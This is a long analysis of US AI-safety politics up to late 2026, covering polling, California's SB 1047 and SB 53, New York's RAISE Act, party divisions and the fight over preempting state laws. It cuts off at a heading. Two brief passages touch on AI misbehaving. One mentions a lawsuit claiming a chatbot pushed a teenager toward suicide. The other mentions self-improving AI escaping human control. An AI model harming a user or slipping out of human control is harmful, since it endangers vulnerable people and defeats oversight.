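Survey respondents can support a rule without giving anything up or basing their vote on it. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Both questions were about AI alone, so a voter who answered yes may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Exit polls and ballot measures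 from November 2026 are better evidence of what influenced people's votes.

Neither party has firmly won voters' trust on AI. In the September poll, 42% of voters trusted Democrats more on the issue and 29% trusted Republicans more. The other 29% saw no difference or had no opinion, the highest such share among the seven issues in the poll, compared with 9% for immigration. In an earlier Fox News poll, Democrats led by only 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. This helps groups that want to work with both parties, because an official can still take up AI safety without adopting the other party's issue.

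### Do officials divide in the same way?

The best evidence on change among officials comes from a survey of local US officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Overall support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, from 43% to 68%, which narrowed the gap between the parties, though Democrats remained more supportive.

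Party made less difference to what the officials expected AI to do. They became more pessimistic between the two waves. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall impact to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative, but by 2023 only 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it contributed to the change, but two surveys a year apart cannot prove that.

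State legislators disagreed less about whether to regulate AI than about how. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 of them in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. Because the sample is so small, the true gap between the parties on formal regulation could be roughly 12 to 46 points.

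The same researchers followed four state AI laws through their legislatures and found that bipartisan agreement broke down when a bill touched an older partisan dispute. In 2019, Idaho's Republican legislature unanimously passed a law requiring transparency in the algorithms that assess defendants before trial, after its sponsors dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. With support from both parties, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. When legislators proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted no. A Colorado law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

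*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found stronger public support for making AI systems accurate and safe than for correcting their biases. A policy group may have good reasons to add bias rules to a safety bill, but it will probably lose some Republican support by doing so.

The Senate's rejection of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 showed that many Republicans would not follow the industry's preferred policy. Some Democrats now want to go much further than testing requirements. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump, by contrast, announced an agreement on September 29, 2026, under which AI companies would police themselves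 in place of new federal rules.

National politicians therefore appear more polarized than voters, though much of the gap comes from differences within the Republican Party. Mandatory safety reviews are probably closer to what most Republican voters want than Trump's voluntary agreement was. But a Republican in Congress who votes for them risks a fight with the president, who has more influence over Republican primaries than polling on AI does.

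## Why are Democrats and progressives divided over frontier AI safety policy?

Few Democrats in Congress still argue against regulating AI companies, but the party is divided over what the rules are for. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, some want to stop the discrimination and surveillance that AI already makes easier, and some want to take power and money away from the companies that build it. A fourth group shares some of these aims but worries about hurting an industry based mostly in Democratic states.

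| Position | Examples | First priority | What could break an alliance with a safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Scott Wiener, Alex Bores | Safety duties for the largest developers | Giving up state laws for a weak federal one |
| Caution about innovation | Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Lori Trahan | Federal rules that leave room for new products | Strict liability or a patchwork of state laws |
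| Rights and civil liberties | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Center for AI and Digital Policy | Protection from bias and surveillance | A bill that covers only catastrophes |
| Labor | AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation | Jobs and working conditions | A deal that overrides state protections |
| Populism | Senator Bernie Sanders, Make the Road Action | Public control of AI companies, limits on data centers | Money from AI companies |

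The same person can hold more than one of these positions. Representative Ro Khanna co-chaired Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, but he represents part of Silicon Valley and in 2024 asked California's governor to veto the country's most ambitious AI safety bill. Labor is also split, since construction unions have generally welcomed data centers, which employ their members.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

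Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the full bill early the next year. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and take reasonable steps against any danger they found. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

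The main backers of California's SB 1047 came from different parts of the left. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked on catastrophic risk, Encode Justice was a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action campaigned on economic policy. The three responded jointly to Governor Newsom's veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

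On August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the state's AI bill if it passed. Members of Congress rarely intervene in state legislation like this, and Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* noted that several of the eight came from Silicon Valley. The eight wrote that methods for assessing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill largely ignored demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. They also expected it to put California's economy at risk while improving safety little, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

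Wiener had already answered most of this four days earlier, in a reply to a letter Lofgren had sent on her own. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he argued that a legislature that waits for settled standards will never act, and that the federal standards agency had just published a detailed draft. He also denied that the bill would make developers responsible for shutting down open-source models, which anyone can download and change. The shutdown duty applied only while a model was in the developer's possession.

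That dealt with only part of the open-source complaint. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted AI regulation but not this bill. He told Roll Call that a developer who had done all the proper tests might still be liable for what someone else did with a modified version.

Where the members' donors and voters work does not fully explain the opposition. Wiener's own district included the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of the eight Democrats represented areas far from Silicon Valley. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another signer, had also helped write an early federal AI law in 2020, as they pointed out in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats. The members argued for the same outcome that served the industry's interests, so it is hard to tell whether their arguments or those interests mattered more.

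Before the final votes, Wiener weakened the bill. An early version would have created a new state department to enforce the rules, but the amended version relied on a Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Both chambers passed it easily, but the opposition kept growing. Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry association, joined free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and TechFreedom in asking for a veto (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

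Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by size and cost. He argued that it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large ones. But he also said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he remained open to a state law based on better evidence.

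After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on those ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks.

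SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest companies, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive. The bigger change was that SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, while SB 53 requires them to publish a safety plan and follow it.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, ARI's president, Brad Carson, wrote to Democrats who had opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and members who had asked for the veto. He urged them to lead in Congress on the parts of the bill they had said they supported, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. This approach was sensible because Lofgren had just said that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends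 Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and a group could hold her to that more easily if it had not called her a tool of the industry over the previous month.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York had a similar argument over a single bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Alex Bores, a Democratic state Assembly member and former software engineer, sponsored it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Both chambers passed it in June 2025. The version they passed, like SB 1047, would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

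Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, did not act on the bill for six months, while technology companies lobbied for a veto and safety advocates for a signature. She signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislative leaders, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it afterward. The amendments replaced much of the original text with language close to California's, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

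| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Model cost over $100 million to train | Company revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Company revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
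| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

In both states, Democratic legislators were willing to ban the release of dangerous models, but Democratic governors were not. A safety group therefore needs some idea of what the governor will sign, as well as a friendly sponsor and a large majority. Wiener and Bores both decided that a transparency law was worth having without the ban, and a safety group has to make that decision in advance.

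Both men then ran for Congress. Gage lists Wiener among the winners in November 2026. Bores was the first candidate that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, set out to defeat.

### Present harms and catastrophic ones

The eight House Democrats used an argument that rights advocates had been making since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Its strongest version concerns evidence and accountability. If hiring software rejects older applicants, investigators can measure the effect, find the people it harmed and hold the employer liable, but no one can measure the chance that a future model will help start a pandemic. A company may satisfy a law about such risks by publishing a long document, and its executives gain influence as the experts on a danger that only they can describe.

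Advocates of frontier safety reply that a court can compensate a rejected applicant but cannot undo a pandemic, so a law that waits for proof of harm will come too late to prevent the worst harms. They argue that even a small probability may justify action, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a million people means a thousand deaths on average. Critics answer that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and that multiplying any guess by a large enough imagined death toll can make the risk look important.

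Much of the dispute depends on whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. California offers some evidence that it doesn't have to. Wiener listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and pointed out that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those too. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 other AI bills that session, by the count a technology lawyer gave Roll Call. Wiener acknowledged that Congress is different because it often combines many proposals on a subject into one package. A provision on bias can then compete with one on bioweapons for a place in the only bill that advances.

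The two sides also have less to argue about than they did in 2023, when hacking with AI was a standard example of a future danger. By November 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was citing recent cyber disruptions as a reason to act immediately, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

Cooperation has been easiest on how AI policy gets made and on keeping state laws. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights and democratic oversight, and Encode Justice, the youth group that later backed SB 1047, sent a joint letter to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. They supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but objected to his off-the-record meetings on AI. The center's leaders, Hickok and Rotenberg, repeated the complaint in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (November 2026). In a 2025 letter published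 by Representative Matsui's office, California House Democrats defended their state's AI laws against a federal moratorium, citing examples such as a rule on the use of AI to communicate with patients.

The broadest alliance formed in June 2026 against a draft federal AI framework that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked on it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI all opposed overriding state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). On the day the draft came out, the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them, Ted Lieu of California, added that the commission spoke only for itself and would propose its own framework to the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the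 end of the year.

Safety groups face a difficult choice. Trahan did what a group seeking a bipartisan law would want from a Democrat, but unions, civil liberties advocates and safety advocates all rejected a central part of the resulting draft. Steve Scalise, the House Republican majority leader, did not adopt it either. A group that joins the alliance against preemption gains powerful allies on the left, but the alliance's members agree mainly on what to stop and would probably find it much harder to agree on a federal law.

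### Sanders and the populists

In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers. In June 2026, he announced a plan for the government to take a 50% stake in major AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund like the one Norway built with oil money. The fund would pay dividends to the public or finance programs such as Medicare. The government's voting shares and board seats would let it block harmful decisions. Sanders suggested that the president could nominate the public's board members, subject to Senate approval.

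Roll Call reported that President Trump, an unlikely supporter, backed part of this idea, saying he would discuss government stakes with AI companies. But a government that owns half of an AI company earns more when the company grows faster, so it may be less willing to slow the company down for safety reasons. Control over the companies would also pass to each new president.

After the midterm elections, Sanders went further and declared AI a national emergency, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Opponents argue that a US pause would help China. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government had a legal way to impose a pause on the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely.

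Other populists start from household costs. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of Make the Road Action, which organizes working-class and immigrant voters, describe their canvassing in In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. More than 77% of the voters they surveyed in part of Pennsylvania worried about the growth of data centers, especially because of electric bills. They want public oversight of AI safety, along with a jobs guarantee, a tax on AI companies and an end to the industry's political influence. Voters also told the canvassers they were concerned about technology companies' role in immigration enforcement.

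Populists can offer a safety group the volunteers and public anger that research institutes lack. They may also agree with the group's most worried members more closely than any moderate does, since Sanders wants to stop the development of superintelligence outright. But a group that joins populist campaigns may have to explain to Republican offices why it is working with people who also fight immigration enforcement. Its funding may be a problem on the left as well. Guardrails Alliance, a populist group, wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which could apply to Anthropic's gifts to safety groups as easily as to an investor's gifts to their opponents.

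### What Democrats campaigned against

The best count of Democratic advertising comes from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wanted Democrats to run against the technology industry. For *The AI Election* (2026), the group searched television, radio and online advertisements from July 1 to October 30 for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", and found them in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democratic campaigns used such messages in 125 of those races and Republican campaigns in 28, so candidates of both parties must have used them in at least 17. The group put total spending at about $60 million "by some estimates".

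The group admits that it missed some advertisements, because its service did not monitor every station or any streaming television, and argues that this only strengthens its results. The omission does strengthen the finding about the total, but not necessarily the one about the ratio. The group's online search gave priority to candidates and prominent PACs, and the two PACs it names, End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, mostly support Democrats, so it may have missed more advertisements on the Republican side.

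The search also provides little evidence about frontier AI safety. The listed phrases do not include "artificial intelligence", and a complaint about a data center's water use could count as a match. Tech Oversight found that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. Some candidates did warn about the dangers of AI, but the analysis does not show how many.

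New Democratic members will therefore arrive in January with a record of attacking technology companies, but many will have promised voters nothing about testing models. A safety group can try to connect the two issues by arguing that companies too powerful to be trusted with electricity prices should not be trusted to test their own products. That argument should be easy to make to these members but would be riskier to repeat in public, because most of the advertisements used technology companies to attack Republicans.

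### The Senate dispute over an AI committee

By November 2026, Senate Democrats were debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). At least two had already asked for a select committee, a panel that one chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senator Gallego's office listed workers, children, civil rights and energy among the topics the committee should study (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

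The idea then became part of a leadership contest when Van Hollen challenged Schumer for majority leader, promising mandatory safeguards for AI companies and liability for the harm they cause. He said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI and argued that its existing rules could not keep up with the technology (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

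On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates to ask for their plans. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) describes him as a moderate who wants to compete with China while regulating frontier models as strictly as airplanes or nuclear weapons. In his letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked for independent evaluation of AI models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human involvement.

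In his reply, Van Hollen also supported mandatory independent evaluations and limits on self-improvement that could let AI escape human control. But he preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers, to help develop bipartisan bills, while existing committees did more to oversee the industry. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wanted a joint committee, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 for atomic energy, which was unusually strong because it could send bills directly to both chambers. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the Democrats who would chair the existing committees, and did not commit him to a new one.

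A select committee would be quicker to create, since the House has no say in it. A joint committee could settle differences between the chambers early, but both would have to agree to create it. Existing chairs have reason to resist either kind if it takes bills away from them. A bipartisan forum can also serve one party's purposes. Hickenlooper argued in his letter that a select committee would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust", which gives Republicans reason to be wary of joining and policy groups reason to be careful about how they promote the idea.

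Schumer won the secret ballot on December 1. He and Van Hollen agreed on most issues, and Van Hollen's supporters ranged from Sanders to Slotkin, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), so the result was not a vote on AI policy. But Schumer's win makes it more likely that existing committees will write the first bills. A safety group will then need allies on several of them, including some it would not have chosen. Sanders, for instance, leads the Democratic side of the committee that handles labor and is in line to chair it in January, so a group that avoids him over the pause may still need his help with a bill on AI and jobs.

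## Why are Republicans divided between deregulation and AI safeguards?

Republicans in Washington broadly agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how much to trust AI companies. President Trump and his technology advisers want few rules. Many populists, family groups and Republican governors want protections for children, workers and local communities, and in 2025 they helped defeat an industry-backed ban on state AI laws.

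### What each camp wants

David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar and still advises the president, is the best-known deregulator. He argues that rules slow the United States down in a race with China. He also makes an economic argument, warning in November 2025 that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession, according to Weigel's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). Sacks doubts the motives behind some warnings about AI. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over fears about AI in September 2026, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

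Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, favors a light federal law. A paper on the committee's website contrasts "entrepreneurial freedom" with the "command-and-control policies of Europe" and treats Trump's 2024 victory as a vote against European-style rules. That reading is generous, since AI was a minor issue in the election. But Cruz's approach allows some safety rules. In September 2026, he and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Coxon's resignation, which Sacks had dismissed, was a large part of their motive. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged within a week that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms.

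National-security conservatives also want to beat China, but they worry about who gets access to the most powerful American models. In June 2026 the administration held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sacks objected that the country would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. By then, two security evaluations had found Chinese systems equal to the best American ones at cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, holding back an American model does little to keep such abilities from China.

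Populist, family and religious conservatives distrust AI companies. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that polled voters on preemption, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because Sacks represented an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Toscano wanted Trump to hear from child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has concentrated on electricity bills and on who is liable when an AI agent causes damage, while Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has focused on children and on artists whose voices and faces AI can copy. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objects to the power of a small elite. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for mandatory government review of the most powerful models before release, as the Washington Examiner's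 *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

Some conservatives have looked for a position between these camps. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supports action against some state AI laws but wants to spare others. Its paper *An America First Federal AI Framework* separates "protections, such as child safety and transparency" from "ideological mandates" like Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. By that test, California's transparency law, SB 53, looks more like a protection than a mandate, although many in the industry would like to override it too.

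### The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws

Cruz suggested a pause on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025, and the House passed a ten-year moratorium that month as part of Trump's budget bill. Using the budget bill avoided a filibuster, but the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to budget matters, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI infrastructure.

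The Senate parliamentarian accepted this funding condition, but it gave opponents a new argument. The bill set aside $500 million for AI, but advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose access to the whole $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Republican senators with no particular view on AI had reason to care about rural internet service.

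The coalition against the moratorium already included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Garcia called the moratorium a license to market dangerous products "with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium.

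Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent in the Senate. On the last weekend of June they agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Cruz said that Trump supported this version. The agreement lasted about a day. Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, led what *Senate drops AI moratorium budget bill* calls a day of "furious backlash from the populist right", while advocacy groups argued that a loophole would still strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists.

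Blackburn withdrew on Monday night, saying that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

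The margin exaggerates Republican opposition. If every Democrat voted for the amendment, it needed only four Republican votes, two of which came from Blackburn and Collins, so the outcome depended on a handful of senators. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports that the moratorium "lost virtually all support before a vote". Once it was going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that even Cruz voted to remove it, remarking that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

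### Why the compromise collapsed

In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen credits Bannon with a successful assault on the measure. The timing supports this, since Blackburn accepted a compromise over the weekend and abandoned it after a day of attacks from people Republican voters listen to. Bannon and Davis were also hard to dismiss as allies of the Democrats, because they were fighting a deal that Cruz said Trump supported. An AI safety group making the same argument would have risked little, since its donors and friends already opposed the moratorium. It would also have had no audience of conservative voters to turn against a senator.

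But Blackburn had opposed the moratorium before the backlash, so the influence of conservative media cannot explain why she needed persuading in the first place. Three other explanations have some evidence.

States' rights mattered most to the governors and to some House Republicans. "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI," Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that November, when the idea came back. Blackburn objected more narrowly to removing state laws and putting nothing in their place. She said in 2025 that states needed their laws until Congress passed its own protections, which could then override them. In 2026 she proposed such federal protections in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, under the title *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

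Child safety fits her record better. It was her stated reason for withdrawing, and it also explains why a bereaved parent's letter mattered to both parties. But the compromise exempted child safety laws, so either the loophole persuaded her that the exemption was worthless, or the backlash made the deal too politically damaging to defend. She faced both arguments at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which one led her to withdraw.

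Concern about losing federal internet grants probably swayed some of the other Republicans. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republicans objected to the risk to those grants as well as to the loss of state laws they valued. Senators could check the grant figures for their own states, so they did not have to trust whoever made the argument.

Most likely, child safety, state laws and broadband money gave Republicans reasons to oppose the moratorium, and conservative populists then made it dangerous for them to compromise. AI safety groups belonged to the coalition, but their main concern was largely absent from the closing arguments. Neither Blackburn nor Cantwell mentioned catastrophic risks in their statements. Blackburn talked about children and artists, and Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate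 Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Cruz instead blamed "outside interests", and listed China, California's Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" among those who "hated the moratorium". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who also opposed it. Their opposition made it much harder to treat the vote as a victory for the left.

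### The later attempts to override state laws

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That language did not become law, and the administration turned to measures that did not require a vote. The table draws partly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

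| Date | Attempt | Legal form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium of ten years, then five | Part of a budget bill | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | New preemption language | Proposed legislation | Not enacted |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Presidential order | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Advice to Congress | Not enacted |
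| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Proposed agency guidance | No court has endorsed its theory |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act | House bill | Not enacted; one sponsor wants to protect stronger state laws |

The executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, the same tactic that had backfired on Cruz. This time the measure was not in a bill, so Republican senators could not strike it. Bannon and his allies could threaten a senator over a vote, but they had much less power over a president their audience supports.

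An order can start a lawsuit, but a court has to decide whether the state law stands. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. Colorado, facing suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice. No court had settled the question of authority by then. The suits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had amended the law before.

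The FRONTIER Act shows what some Republicans would trade for preemption. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the bill after their June draft met wide opposition. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states would keep their general laws and their protections for minors. In November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. That would reassure Blackburn's side, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which they wanted preemption to prevent.

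### Republican arguments after the midterms

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by November 4 were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count left out most of the party's eventual net loss of more than 40 seats and the article does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. The article also found that the parties' average positions were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but that Republicans were much more supportive of data centers.

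Hawley responded to the losses by urging Senate Republicans to act while they still had a majority, including on a national moratorium on data center construction. Few of his colleagues have gone that far. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost his seat, had proposed making technology companies pay for the power their data centers need. Trump was willing to sign Husted's bill, but it failed in the Senate. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguished a coalition that demands accountability from one that is ready to stop construction nationally. AI safety groups have another reason to be cautious about Hawley's pause, which would not by itself require anyone to test a model.

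Libertarians drew nearly the opposite lesson. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argued that Trump's veto could push a Congress eager for heavy regulation toward a light-touch law. The argument depends on Democrats preferring a modest law to a veto they could campaign against in 2028.

Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, made the most specific proposal two days after the election. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), he argued that the party could win the issue by 2028 if it put Trump's AI accord into law.

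The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee review the internal and external auditors' reports. Some of the companies already did some of these things. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

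The signers and their critics disagreed about how much the document settled. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the document only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a technology research center at Harvard, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

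Spicer's proposal has some support in the accord, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump might find it hard to veto a law based on his own agreement, though earlier that day he had promised not to support calls for guardrails. But Congress would have to settle questions the accord leaves open: which companies the law covers, what standard the auditors apply, who sees their reports, and what happens to a company that fails. Safety groups would want stricter terms than deregulators would.

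Republicans would also have to decide whether such a law overrides state rules. If it overrode them, Republicans would probably repeat their 2025 argument with their own governors and family groups. Otherwise, the industry would get new legal duties without the single national standard it has wanted since the moratorium failed.

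## How did ties to effective altruism become a liability in Washington?

Grants from effective altruist donors became a political problem in two steps. In 2023, journalists and AI researchers asked whether one foundation had too much influence over how Congress approached AI. Starting in 2025, Trump officials and their allies cited many of the same grants to argue that AI safety was a partisan campaign against American technology.

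The movement's reputation had already suffered. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

### The Horizon fellowships

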